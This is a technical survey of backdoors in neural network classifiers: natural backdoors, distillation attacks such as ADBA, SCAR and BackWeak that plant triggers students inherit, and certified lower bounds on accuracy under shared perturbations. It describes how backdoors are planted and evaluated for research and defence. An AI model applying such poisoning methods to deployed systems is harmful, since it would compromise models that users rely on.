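Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 downloaded, unpoisoned networks for patterns resembling 20 published kinds of backdoor trigger. Forty of the networks were image classifiers, 14 processed text and two analysed software. Tao and colleagues found 315 such patterns, with at least one in every network, and call them natural backdoors.

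For a patch, the search has two unknowns. A mask m determines which pixels the patch covers and how strongly, and a pattern δ gives their new values, so the altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

An optimiser adjusts m and δ on a sample of pictures, usually 100 for CIFAR-10 networks and 300 for ImageNet ones, until the network assigns most of them to the target class. A penalty that rises steeply near a size limit keeps the patch small. Tao and colleagues take this limit from the published attack, so they count a natural backdoor only if it is no larger than the planted trigger it resembles.

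Some patches were considerably smaller. In a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet, the search found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture. With the patch added, the network assigned 93.8% of the 50,000 validation pictures to the target class. The planted patch that Tao and colleagues show for comparison covers 4.6% of the picture.

The table gives success rates for some of the patterns they found in 20 CIFAR-10 networks.

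| Change to the picture | Average success | Range across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Half of it replaced by part of another picture | 99.95% | 99.9–100% |
| Small patch | 88.3% | 75.9–95.5% |
| Semi-transparent pattern | 86.4% | 61.3–99.9% |
| Faint stripes | 68.7% | 39.3–86.3% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% | 29.5–94.4% |
| Slight warping | 31.5% | 18.9–46.4% |

These figures are somewhat generous, because Tao and colleagues report the best result from five or six target classes per network and count every test picture, including the tenth that already belong to the target class. The top row is also unsurprising, because when half a picture comes from another source, its correct label is no longer obvious. Even with these allowances, small patches worked on most pictures in all 20 networks. The warping trigger, however, rarely arises without poisoning, so a network that responds strongly to one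 has probably been poisoned.

Natural backdoors seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues computed patterns jointly on three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on other architectures trained on the same images, where most succeeded more than 70% of the time. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives an example from ImageNet, where a tennis ball can act as a trigger although nobody planted it.

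Tao and colleagues argue that natural backdoors differ from UAPs because a UAP changes the pixels almost invisibly and has no particular target class. That is true of the original UAPs, but targeted versions exist. A natural patch is best thought of as a targeted UAP whose budget limits how many pixels change. Such natural backdoors also cause false alarms in tools that look for planted ones.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures perturbed to raise its loss, does not always remove these patterns. Tao and colleagues tested five adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet, which differed in the permitted length ‖v‖₂ of the training perturbations. When the limit was small, the search found patches that succeeded more than 70% of the time. At a limit of 5.0 it found no patch small enough to count, but the network's clean accuracy was only 56.1%, compared with 75.8%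 for a normally trained one.

For changes of style, such as colour filters, success fell to 20% at a limit of 1.0, where clean accuracy was 70.4%, but was 60% at a limit of 3.0. Stronger adversarial training may not consistently help against such changes, or the search may have done badly on one of the networks.

### Testing the trigger on a benign network

If clean networks respond to some patterns anyway, an experiment on backdoors needs a control. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, argue that researchers should try every trigger on a benign network, meaning one that nobody has poisoned. A true backdoor trigger should have almost no effect there. Let k₀(x) be the benign network's answer on input x, and t the target class. Wang and Zhao call a trigger v weak if

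P[ k₀(x + v) = t ] ≤ P[ k₀(x) = t ] + τ

where τ is a small tolerance, usually 0.1. The left side is how often the benign network outputs the target class when the trigger is present. The first term on the right is how often it does so anyway.

Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the benign network classifies 10% of ordinary pictures as "bird". A weak trigger may raise that rate to at most 20%. A pattern that raises it to 70%, and makes a poisoned network classify 95% of pictures as "bird", therefore fails the test. It gains 60 percentage points without any poisoning, and the poisoning adds only 25. A white square that scores 95% on the poisoned network and 11% on the benign one gains 84 points from the poisoning and only one without it.

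The subtraction is only a rough guide, because two networks trained separately will differ a little even without poisoning, and a poisoned network may respond to a pattern for a different reason than a clean one does. But the second number is needed to distinguish the two examples, since the 95% is the same in both.

### ADBA, SCAR and the weak triggers

Wang and Zhao applied the test to attacks on knowledge distillation, a method in which a developer trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher". The attacker publishes a teacher with a backdoor and hopes that students will inherit the backdoor even though the developer trains them only on clean pictures. ADBA and SCAR, two earlier attacks of this kind, optimise their triggers much as one computes a targeted UAP. Wang and Zhao's own attack, BackWeak, uses triggers that pass the test.

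The table gives attack success rates on benign and backdoored networks. ImageNet-50 is a random selection of 50 ImageNet classes. Each dataset had nine student networks, covering three designs and three distillation methods.

| Attack and dataset | Benign teacher | Backdoored teacher | Benign students | Students of backdoored teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 97.6% | 85.4–97.0% | 89.8–96.8% |
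| ADBA, ImageNet-50 | 1.2% | 90.1% | 0.8–1.4% | 53.8–96.0% |
| BackWeak, CIFAR-10 | 4.9% | 100.0% | 3.4–4.5% | 60.8–99.9% |
| BackWeak, ImageNet-50 | 5.8% | 99.9% | 2.3–4.0% | 69.7–98.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the ADBA trigger worked almost as well without a backdoor as with one. It fooled the benign teacher on 94.4% of pictures, and poisoning raised this by only 3 points while lowering the teacher's clean accuracy from 90.6% to 73.8%. In six of the nine comparisons between students, the trigger worked better on the benign student than on the one with a poisoned teacher. Wang and Zhao had to write their own version of ADBA because no public code existed, so the original may have done better, although probably no version could gain much over 94.4%.

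ADBA's trigger passes the test on ImageNet-50, where it has almost no effect on benign networks. Wang and Zhao suggest that the larger pictures weaken it, although this can't be a general rule, since the first UAPs worked on ImageNet pictures. The 90.1% on the backdoored teacher is still misleading, because adding the trigger raised that network's share of target-class answers by only 17.6 points. The network must therefore have given the target label to roughly 70% of pictures without the trigger, and its clean accuracy had fallen from 74.1% to 27.3%. Testing the trigger on a benign network doesn't detect this problem, so researchers also need to report how often the poisoned network outputs the target class on clean inputs.

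Wang and Zhao also weakened ADBA's trigger in steps. As its gain on a benign CIFAR-10 teacher fell from 85 points to 71, 55 and 0, attack success on a student of the poisoned teacher fell from 91.6% to 86.2%, 76.2% and 6.7%. So most of this attack's effect comes from the trigger's ability to fool clean networks.

In SCAR, a more elaborate attack, the trigger has no effect on the teacher, which therefore looks safe when tested, but it does affect students trained on that teacher. Wang and Zhao suspected that the trigger was a UAP that works on any network, and that the teacher had merely been trained to resist it. To test this, they built a simplified version without the simulated students that SCAR uses to prepare the backdoor for distillation. This version optimises a UAP-like trigger and then trains the teacher to classify pictures with the trigger correctly.

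The simplified attack still worked with a trigger budget of 32/255. The teacher gave the target label to 1.5% of pictures carrying the trigger, while its students gave it to 84% to 88%. But the same trigger raised the rate at which a benign teacher gave the target label by 89.8 percentage points. At 8/255, that rate rose by 14.4 points, still above the tolerance, and the attack succeeded on students less than 5% of the time. When Wang and Zhao replaced the trigger with one of their own weak triggers, the attack succeeded on students about 2% of the time.

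These experiments show that a masked UAP is enough to reproduce SCAR's behaviour. Wang and Zhao tested only the simplified version, so the full method may still do something more. However, SCAR's developers had found that the attack failed completely when they replaced the optimised trigger with a simple patch, which also suggests that the attack depends on the optimised trigger.

BackWeak optimises its triggers in a similar way, but caps how well they may work on a benign network. The attacker then fine-tunes a benign teacher on data with 30% of the images poisoned. As the table shows, nearly all of the success comes from this step. Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points. Even a plain white square of 5 by 5 pixels had a success rate of 98.5% on the backdoored teacher and 75% to 91% on its students, though it had raised target-class answers on the benign teacher by just 0.6 points.

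BackWeak also gives some of the best evidence that a trigger is easier to plant when the network already partly responds to it. On ImageNet-50, Wang and Zhao relaxed the cap so that the trigger's gain on the benign teacher rose from 6.7 to 21.3 points. Success on students rose from 42.8% to 88.8% with one distillation method and from 75.3% to 95.5% with another. The teacher's clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 71.9% to 72.7%. Wang and Zhao's explanation is that a stronger trigger already moves images closer to the target class, so the network has to distort its decision boundary less to learn the backdoor.

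### Whether tampering defines a backdoor

Gao and colleagues call a UAP a "ghost" backdoor but distinguish it from a real one because an attacker can freely choose a real backdoor's trigger and that trigger succeeds more often. Neither difference always holds. An attacker who uses a UAP as a trigger gives up that choice, and the natural patch in VGG16 worked about as often as the BadNets stickers did on stop signs.

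Tao and colleagues define a backdoor vulnerability without reference to tampering. A network has one if it is accurate on ordinary inputs, one fixed transformation sends most inputs to a target class, and people would still give the altered inputs their original labels. They compare this to software, where a flaw counts as a security hole whether a saboteur or a careless programmer put it there. Some current work uses "backdoor" just as broadly. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes exploiting biases already present in a deployed model as a form of backdoor activation, but notes that the vast majority of backdoor attacks require somebody to install something.

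The broad definition makes sense for a person who relies on the network, because a wrong answer does the same harm whatever its cause. The cause matters more to anyone who wants to repair the network. Methods for removing backdoors are meant to erase what the poisoning added, and as Wang and Zhao point out, there is little to erase when the trigger is a UAP. Tao and colleagues similarly found that several repair methods designed for planted backdoors hardly affected natural ones. A researcher who mistakes a UAP for a backdoor could therefore conclude that the backdoor is unusually hard to remove, even though the poisoning had added little to the network.

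The narrower definition is therefore more useful for comparing attacks and defences, provided it is treated as a matter of degree, because the tolerance of 0.1 is a convention. BackWeak's strongest trigger on ImageNet-50 exceeded that tolerance, with a gain of 21.3 points on the benign teacher. It succeeded 99.98% of the time on the backdoored teacher, however, so most of its effect came from tampering. Reporting both the gain on the benign teacher and the success rate on the backdoored one is more informative than deciding whether the pattern counts as a trigger.

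Inspecting the training data doesn't settle the matter either. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, a planted trigger can't be distinguished from a feature that was already there. The benign-network test avoids this problem, but it needs a benign network for comparison. Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves can easily train one, but somebody who has downloaded a suspicious network usually doesn't have one.

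Such a user can still search the network for patterns that make it predict one class, but even in a poisoned network, such a pattern need not use the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives the example of a perturbation that makes a network classify a picture of a cat as a dog. The perturbation may have activated the backdoor, or it may have imitated the features the network normally uses to recognise dogs, and the success rate does not indicate which.

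## Proving a minimum accuracy under any shared perturbation

Attacks can only set an upper limit on a network's robustness. Proving a lower limit requires accounting for every pattern within the budget. Zeng and colleagues developed the first method that does this for shared perturbations. It produces a certificate, a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy on a batch of pictures stays at or above some figure whichever single pattern within the budget the attacker adds to every one of them. They call this figure the certified robust rate (CRR).

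The method needs only the finished network and a batch of correctly labelled pictures. A single certificate covers both UAPs and backdoor triggers if the pattern stays within the budget. Earlier certificates against backdoors needed the training data and worked only for particular learning algorithms. Other research certifies the training process instead of the finished network. For example, *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) computes provable limits on the effect of tampered training data.

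### What the certificate bounds

For a batch of n pictures, let m_ij(v) be the lead of picture i's true class over the wrong class j after the attacker adds v:

m_ij(v) = s(x_i + v, y_i) − s(x_i + v, j)

The network classifies picture i correctly if this lead is positive for every wrong class j. The accuracy A(v) is the share of pictures it classifies correctly, and R(ε) is again the lowest A(v) over all patterns v within the budget.

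Calculating R(ε) exactly is NP-hard even for one picture and a small network, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, note that an exact verifier called Reluplex can take several hours on one input to a network with 300 neurons. Zeng and colleagues therefore settle for a number that may be lower than R(ε) but can't be higher. Any pattern v that an attacker has found gives a limit on the other side:

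CRR ≤ R(ε) ≤ A(v)

If a network has a CRR of 60% and the most damaging known pattern lowers its accuracy to 85%, its worst-case accuracy is between those two figures. Finding a more damaging pattern or proving a higher minimum would narrow that range.

### Replacing the network with straight lines

The difficulty comes from the network's activation functions. In many image classifiers, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and passes on max(0, z), a function called ReLU. A perturbation can switch a ReLU on or off by changing the sign of z. With 3,000 ReLUs there are up to 2³⁰⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, too many to check one by one.

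Linear relaxation avoids this by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines, one never above it and one never below it. Suppose the perturbation can move the ReLU's input z anywhere between −2 and 2. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of this range, 0 at z = −2 and 2 at z = 2, so its equation is z/2 + 1. The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. If the perturbation can't change the sign of z, the ReLU is already a straight line over the whole range, so the relaxation is exact.

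CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, works back from the output to the input, replacing every ReLU with one of its two lines until only a linear function of the pixels remains. To get a lower bound on the output, it uses the lower line where a ReLU raises the output and the upper line where a ReLU reduces it. For a network with more than 10,000 neurons, this took about a minute on one processor core. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) automated the procedure for general network architectures in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, and Zeng and colleagues use their software.

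The result is a linear bound on every lead, valid for every v within the budget:

m_ij(v) ≥ a_ij · v + b_ij

The vector a_ij has one coefficient for each pixel value. The dot product a_ij · v is the sum of each coefficient times the change in its pixel value, and b_ij is the value of the bound when v is zero.

A small example shows how the bound arises and how it can fall below the true margin. Suppose there are two classes, the attacker can change one pixel value by an amount v between −1 and 1, and picture A has a margin of 1.5 − max(0, 2v). Here z = 2v runs from −2 to 2, so the upper line gives max(0, 2v) ≤ v + 1, and the margin is at least 0.5 − v. The true margin reaches zero at v = 0.75, but the bound does so at v = 0.5. For values of v between 0.5 and 0.75, the network is still correct, but the bound can't prove it.

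### Why sharing the perturbation helps

Now add a picture B with a margin of 1.5 − max(0, −2v). The same steps give a bound of 0.5 + v.

A sample-wise certificate finds the worst v for each picture separately. This is easy for a linear function, because the worst v moves every pixel value by ε in the harmful direction. The bound then falls to b − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For both A and B this is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the sample-wise certificate guarantees 0% accuracy.

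However, the bound for A is lowest at v = 1, and the bound for B is lowest at v = −1. The two bounds always add up to 1, so no single v can bring both to zero or below. The network therefore classifies at least one of the two pictures correctly for any v, and the certificate for shared perturbations guarantees 50% accuracy.

Better bounds for individual pictures wouldn't help here, because each picture has a perturbation that fools the network. Banerjee and Singh (2024) point out in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* that a verifier that checks each picture separately can never rule out a common perturbation in such a case. Zeng and colleagues instead keep v in the formula until they have the bounds for all the pictures, rather than working out a separate worst case for each one.

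### Finding the worst shared pattern

With two pictures and one pixel, the worst v is easy to see. With 100 pictures and hundreds of pixels, Zeng and colleagues find it with a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. The entries of v can take any value between −ε and ε. The other variables are binary, so each is either 0 or 1:

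- q_i is 1 if the bounds prove that the network classifies picture i correctly under v, and 0 if they don't.
- h_ij is 1 if class j is the hardest rival for picture i under v, meaning the wrong class with the lowest bound, and 0 otherwise. Each picture has exactly one hardest rival.

The program chooses v to minimise the average of the q_i, and the minimum is the CRR.

The h variables are needed because the network has to beat every rival class, so only the hardest rival, the one with the lowest bound, matters. Suppose a picture of a cat has a bound of 0.5 − v against "dog" and 0.9 + v against "truck". At v = 0.6 the bounds are −0.1 and 1.5, so "dog" is the hardest rival, and q is 0 because its bound isn't positive. At v = −0.3 the bounds are 0.8 and 0.6, so "truck" is the hardest rival, and q is 1 because its bound is positive.

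Without further constraints, the solver could set every q_i to 0 and report a CRR of zero. A constraint therefore ties each q_i to the bounds:

−τ(1 − q_i) ≤ Σ_j h_ij (a_ij · v + b_ij) ≤ τ q_i

The sum in the middle is the bound for the hardest rival, since all the other h_ij are zero. The constant τ is larger than any value the sum can take. If q_i is 0, the right-hand side is 0, so the solver can count a picture as lost only if v brings the picture's bound to zero or below. If q_i is 1, the bound can lie anywhere from 0 to τ. The sum multiplies binary variables by quantities that depend on v, but solvers can rewrite such products in linear form.

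Zeng and colleagues prove that the program gives exactly the lowest accuracy that the linear bounds allow, so any slack in the certificate comes from the linear relaxation.

There is one q for each picture and one h for each picture and wrong class, so a batch of n pictures with K classes needs n × K binary variables, or 1,000 for 100 pictures and ten classes. The size of the network doesn't affect this number, because the relaxation reduces the network to the coefficients a_ij and b_ij. An exact program would need a binary variable for each picture and each ReLU that v might switch. With 3,000 ReLUs and 100 pictures, that could mean 300,000 variables, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

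The method's run time still depends heavily on batch size. Banerjee and Singh timed it on batches of 20 handwritten digits or ten CIFAR-10 pictures, where it took between 0.9 and 3.5 seconds. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the time rose from 3.5 seconds with ten pictures to 91.7 seconds with 25. The sample-wise check of those 25 pictures took 0.04 seconds.

### Results on batches of 100 pictures

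Zeng and colleagues tested three convolutional networks on MNIST handwritten digits and two small residual networks on CIFAR-10. Some networks were trained normally and others adversarially with PGD. The table gives the certified accuracy for some of the networks and budgets. Each figure is an average over three runs, each with 100 randomly chosen images.

| Network | Training | Budget | Sample-wise certificate | CRR for a shared pattern |
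|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-small, digits | Normal | 4/255 | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| Conv-small, digits | Normal | 8/255 | 52.3% | 63.3% |
| Conv-4-layer, digits | Normal | 6/255 | 69.0% | 78.7% |
| Conv-4-layer, digits | Normal | 8/255 | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| Conv-big, digits | Normal | 4/255 | 41.7% | 45.3% |
| Conv-big, digits | Normal | 8/255 | 0% | 0% |
| Conv-small, digits | PGD at 32/255 | 32/255 | 34.7% | 44.3% |
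| Conv-4-layer, digits | PGD at 32/255 | 32/255 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| Conv-big, digits | PGD at 32/255 | 16/255 | 69.7% | 70.7% |
| Conv-big, digits | PGD at 32/255 | 32/255 | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-2B, CIFAR-10 | PGD at 8/255 | 1/255 | 43.3% | 46.3% |
| ResNet-2B, CIFAR-10 | PGD at 8/255 | 3/255 | 28.7% | 33.0% |
| ResNet-4B, CIFAR-10 | PGD at 8/255 | 1/255 | 51.0% | 54.7% |
| ResNet-4B, CIFAR-10 | PGD at 8/255 | 3/255 | 0% | 0% |

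Accounting for the shared pattern raised certified accuracy by up to 12.7 percentage points. The gain was largest where the sample-wise certificate covered about 35% to 70% of pictures. There is little left to gain when it already covers nearly every picture. When it covers very few, the bounds can be so loose that a single pattern makes them all fail.

The results varied a lot from run to run. For the adversarially trained Conv-small at 32/255, the standard deviation of the CRR was 9.4 points, almost as large as the gain of 9.7. This makes the size of the gain less certain, but not its direction, because with the same linear bounds the shared certificate can never be lower than the sample-wise one.

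A CRR of zero only means the method proved nothing, and the true accuracy could still be high. This matters when comparing networks of different sizes. Conv-big has about two million weights and Conv-small about 90,000, yet Conv-big had the worst CRR of the three digit networks. Zeng and colleagues suggest that its looser bounds may be the reason. Each additional layer of relaxed ReLUs adds some error, so a large network can have a low CRR without being easier to attack.

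Larger networks did not always have a lower CRR. Conv-4-layer differs from Conv-small only in its padding, which gives it a somewhat larger hidden layer. Its CRR was lower than Conv-small's after normal training and after PGD training at 8/255 and 16/255, but higher after PGD training at 32/255. On CIFAR-10, PGD training at 16/255 reduced the CRR of ResNet-2B to the level of random guessing, while the larger ResNet-4B kept some certified accuracy. Zeng and colleagues think a slightly larger network may have more capacity to benefit from adversarial training. They also use the CRR to rank defences against UAPs, and the looseness of the bounds again affects how the ranking can be interpreted.

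### From the batch to all pictures

The CRR applies to the pictures in the batch, but an attacker will add the pattern to other pictures as well. Zeng and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which says how much to subtract. Suppose somebody draws n pictures at random from the population and computes their CRR. With probability at least 1 − ξ, the network's accuracy on the whole population is at least CRR − t* under every pattern within the budget, where t* is the solution for t of

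(1 + 4t) ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) ln(1/ξ)

Here ξ is the accepted risk of having drawn an unrepresentative batch. The table gives t* in percentage points.

| Pictures in the batch | t* at 90% confidence | t* at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27.6 | 41.0 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 16.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

One correction is enough for infinitely many patterns because the proof only has to consider v*, the pattern that does the most damage to the population as a whole. This pattern doesn't depend on which pictures are in the batch, so whether the bounds certify one picture under v* is independent of whether they certify another. Bennett's inequality, a standard result in probability, then limits how far the share of pictures certified under v* in the batch can exceed the share in the population. The CRR can't be higher than the batch's share, because the program takes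 the minimum over all patterns, including v*. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler alternative, would give slightly smaller corrections of 10.7 points for 100 pictures and 3.4 for 1,000.

A fuller version of the theorem adds back the difference between the network's true accuracy under v* and the accuracy that the linear bounds can certify. Nobody can calculate this difference in practice, but including it shows that tighter linear bounds would bring the guarantee closer to the true accuracy.

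Zeng and colleagues applied the theorem to the normally trained Conv-4-layer at a budget of 6/255. With 1,000 digits, they guaranteed an accuracy of at least 84.73% on the whole population with 90% confidence. Adding back the 3.5 points gives a CRR of about 88.2% on the batch. With 100 digits, the same network and budget gave an average CRR of 78.7%, which would guarantee only 67.2%. A larger batch reduces the correction. It also tends to raise the CRR, because a single pattern has to fool more pictures and can't fit any of them as closely.

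Most of the paper's results use 100 images, so a guarantee for the population would be 11.5 points lower than the figures in its results table. For very small batches, the correction removes most of the certified accuracy. Banerjee and Singh applied the theorem to a normally trained digit network at a budget of about 20/255. With batches of 20 digits, the method of Zeng and colleagues certified 48.0% accuracy on the batch but 20.5% for the population. With batches of 50, the population figure was 33.4%.

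The correction also affects the comparison with sample-wise certificates, which are fast enough to run on all 10,000 MNIST test digits. For the adversarially trained Conv-4-layer at 32/255, the shared certificate gives a CRR of 67.0% on 100 digits, which guarantees 55.5% for the population. If the sample-wise certificate stayed at 54.3% on the full test set, it would guarantee 53.2%, since the correction for 10,000 digits is only 1.1 points. The shared certificate's gain would then shrink from 12.7 points to 2.3, unless it also covered many more than 100 digits.

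*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) shows that a large test set can be certified without an enormous program by splitting it into equal batches, computing a CRR for each, and taking the average. The average is a lower bound on the network's accuracy on the full test set under any one pattern, because the worst pattern for the full set can't do more damage to a batch than the worst pattern for that batch. A sample-wise certificate is the special case in which every batch contains one picture.

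The two results can be combined by certifying the 10,000 test digits in 100 batches of 100. The average of the batch certificates would then hold for the whole test set, and the correction for the population would be 1.1 points instead of 11.5. The certificate on the test set itself would be somewhat lower, however, because averaging allows a different worst pattern in each batch.

### Checks against real attacks

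If the proof and the software are correct, no attack within the budget can push a network's accuracy on the batch below its CRR. Zeng and colleagues tested this on the three digit networks with PGD training at 32/255, using three methods of computing UAPs. DF-UAP reduces the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes. Cos-UAP makes the network's output scores as different as possible from the original ones. Adv-UAP computes a separate adversarial example for each picture, then builds the shared pattern from them.

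The accuracy under attack was above the CRR in every case. An accuracy below the CRR would have revealed a mistake in the proof or the code. But the check can't show how close the CRR is to the true worst case, because a very loose certificate would also pass.

Zeng and colleagues checked the certificate against two backdoors in Conv-small, each planted by poisoning 20% of the training digits. One trigger was a faint pattern that changed no pixel value by more than 5/255. On the poisoned network, the CRR fell steeply before the budget reached 5/255, as it had to if the trigger worked. The CRR did not fall this way when the same architecture was trained on clean data. In the main results, normally trained Conv-small networks had a CRR of 95.0% at 4/255 and 86.3% at 6/255.

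A high CRR therefore limits how often a faint backdoor trigger can succeed. For example, if a batch of 100 pictures, ten from each of ten classes, has a CRR of 95% at 4/255, a trigger within that budget can make the network misclassify at most five of them. Since 90 of the pictures don't belong to the target class, the attack success rate on the batch is at most 5.6%. This holds even if the defender doesn't know what the trigger looks like.

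A low CRR is harder to interpret because a backdoor, an ordinary weakness or loose bounds may cause it. The steep fall was informative in this experiment because Zeng and colleagues could compare the network with a clean copy, which a user who suspects a backdoor usually lacks.

The other backdoor used a BadNets patch. Zeng and colleagues tested it on a network trained from scratch on the poisoned data and on a clean network that they fine-tuned. The CRR was still a correct lower bound, but the results for the poisoned networks looked no different from those for a clean network. To assess visible triggers, they combined the CRR with adversarial training in a separate test for the target class.

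### Where the certificate stops

The BadNets result follows from the budget, which limits how much each pixel value can change but not how many pixels change. The patch needs a budget of 255/255, which allows any perturbation, so the certificate is trivial. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to most traditional backdoors and to UAPs computed without a limit. Limiting the number of changed pixels would suit a small patch better, but the program would then need a different constraint on v, and the linear bounds would have to hold for much larger changes.

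*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that a network with certified robustness to adversarial perturbations is also robust to equivalent backdoors, but that certification doesn't help against physical triggers or semantic triggers, which are features of the scene itself. It also warns that certified defences can damage a model, because some small changes to an input should change the model's output. For example, adding a horizontal line at the top of a handwritten "1" can turn it into a "7".

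The certificate also assumes that the same v is added to every picture. An attacker who could add v = 1 to picture A and v = −1 to picture B in the earlier example would fool the network on both, although the certificate guarantees 50%. Input-aware triggers are designed to differ between pictures, and a blended trigger can also add a different amount to each one. In these cases only the weaker sample-wise certificate is strictly valid.

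The other main limit is scale. Zeng and colleagues certify networks for small images with ten classes, and they describe ImageNet models as an open problem. Their method is limited by the linear relaxation it starts from, which becomes slower and looser as networks grow. More classes also require more binary variables. A batch of 100 images would need 100,000 for ImageNet, compared with 1,000 for a ten-class dataset.

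Later verifiers have gone somewhat further. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* reports certificates for networks trained on TinyImageNet, a version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and fewer classes. Verifying one network on the whole test set took about 18 hours on a desktop computer, with batches of five pictures and a budget of 1/255. The highest certified accuracy was 26.3%, for a network with a clean accuracy of 35.6%.

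## Tighter proofs, and proofs that a network has no backdoor

The 2023 certificate often guarantees much less than the network's true worst-case accuracy. Banerjee and Singh trace much of this gap to the way the method bounds each run of the network (the computation for one picture) separately from input to output, even though the same pattern v is added to every picture. The program that finally combines the pictures therefore doesn't account for how a hidden neuron's value in one run limits its value in another.

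The method also sets the slopes of its straight lines by a standard rule, regardless of what it is trying to prove. It bounds each run only once, and *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) finds the same weakness in the method's first successors. Each later verifier addresses at least one of these problems.

### RaVeN: differences between runs

RaVeN, which Banerjee, Xu and Singh introduced in 2024, computes limits on the difference between two runs at every neuron. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, describe how it carries these limits through the network. With a shared perturbation the starting point is simple, because v cancels out:

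(x_A + v) − (x_B + v) = x_A − x_B

At a layer of weighted sums, RaVeN multiplies the differences by the weights. At a ReLU, the result depends on the signs of the two inputs. If both are negative, both outputs are 0 and so is their difference. If both are positive, the difference passes through unchanged. When the signs are uncertain, RaVeN bounds the difference above and below with straight lines.

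Suppose a ReLU receives 2v + 1 in one run and 2v in the other, with v between −1 and 1. The inputs always differ by 1, so the outputs differ by between 0 and 1. Bounding the ReLU's output with straight lines separately for each run gives, at best, a range of −0.5 to 1.5 for that difference. The extra width accumulates over several layers.

Suresh and colleagues describe RaVeN as significantly more precise than the 2023 certificate. It also needs a lot of computation because it adds constraints at every layer for every run, so they tested it only on batches of five images. On a small digit network with a budget of about 33/255, RaVeN certified 66% accuracy, compared with 63% for RACoon, the verifier that followed it. Across five networks, RaVeN's lead ranged from 0 to 3 percentage points.

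### RACoon: tuning the bounds together

RACoon, by Banerjee and Singh, keeps the linear bounds of the 2023 certificate but adjusts their slopes for several pictures at once. For two pictures with margin bounds a₁·v + b₁ and a₂·v + b₂, it starts from a linear program:

minimise t, subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε, a₁·v + b₁ ≤ t and a₂·v + b₂ ≤ t

The program finds the pattern v that minimises the higher of the two bounds. If the minimum t is positive, at least one bound is positive for every v, so no single pattern fools the network on both pictures.

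RACoon solves the dual of this program, which replaces the search for v with a search for two weights, λ₁ and λ₂. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1:

maximise λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ − ε‖λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂‖₁

A weighted average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one, so any choice of weights gives a valid lower limit on t. For given weights, the average is a linear function of v, and the formula above gives its minimum. The bounds for pictures A and B were 0.5 − v and 0.5 + v. Equal weights cancel their slopes and the minimum t is 0.5, so no common perturbation exists.

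The dual lets RACoon adjust the weights and the ReLU slopes together by gradient ascent. The ascent can stop at any point because every intermediate answer is a valid bound.

Another example shows why tuning them together matters. Picture C has a margin of max(0, 2v) − 0.5 and picture D has a margin of 0.5 − v, again with v between −1 and 1. An attacker can fool the network on C with v = 0 or on D with v = 1, but no single value fools it on both. The lower line for the ReLU may have any slope α between 0 and 1, which gives C a bound of 2αv − 0.5.

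For C alone, the best choice is α = 0, because C's bound then never falls below −0.5, while with α = 1 it falls to −2.5. But with α = 0, both pictures have a bound of −0.5 at v = 1, so the proof fails. With α = 1, the higher of the two bounds is never below 1/6, the value of both at v = 1/3, so the proof succeeds. The slope α = 1 is better for the pair, though much worse for C alone, because it makes C's bound high where D's is low.

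Banerjee and Singh found the same effect in real networks. For a pair of digits and a budget of about 31/255, tuning the slopes separately gave a t of about −0.2. Solving the linear program with those slopes raised t to −0.05, and only tuning the slopes jointly made it positive.

A batch of 20 pictures has more than a million possible groups, so RACoon can't tune them all. It sets aside the pictures that a sample-wise check already certifies, selects the few others that come closest to passing, and tunes small groups of them. It then puts all the resulting bounds into a mixed-integer program like the one in the 2023 certificate. Banerjee and Singh prove that the result is never worse than that certificate's.

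The table gives average certified accuracy over ten batches, each with 20 digit images or ten CIFAR-10 images. IBP, DiffAI and COLT are training methods designed to make networks easier to certify. IBP, or interval bound propagation, does this by passing upper and lower limits for every value through the network during training.

| Network and training | Budget | Sample-wise | 2023 certificate | RACoon |
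|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall, digits, normal | 20/255 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| ConvSmall, digits, PGD | 26/255 | 70.5% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| ConvSmall, digits, COLT | 38/255 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| IBPMedium, digits, IBP | 51/255 | 80.5% | 82.0% | 93.5% |
| ConvBig, digits, DiffAI | 51/255 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% |
| ConvSmall, CIFAR-10, normal | 1/255 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| ConvSmall, CIFAR-10, PGD | 3/255 | 21.0% | 26.0% | 29.0% |
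| IBPSmall, CIFAR-10, IBP | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% |
| IBPMedium, CIFAR-10, IBP | 3/255 | 46.0% | 50.0% | 71.0% |
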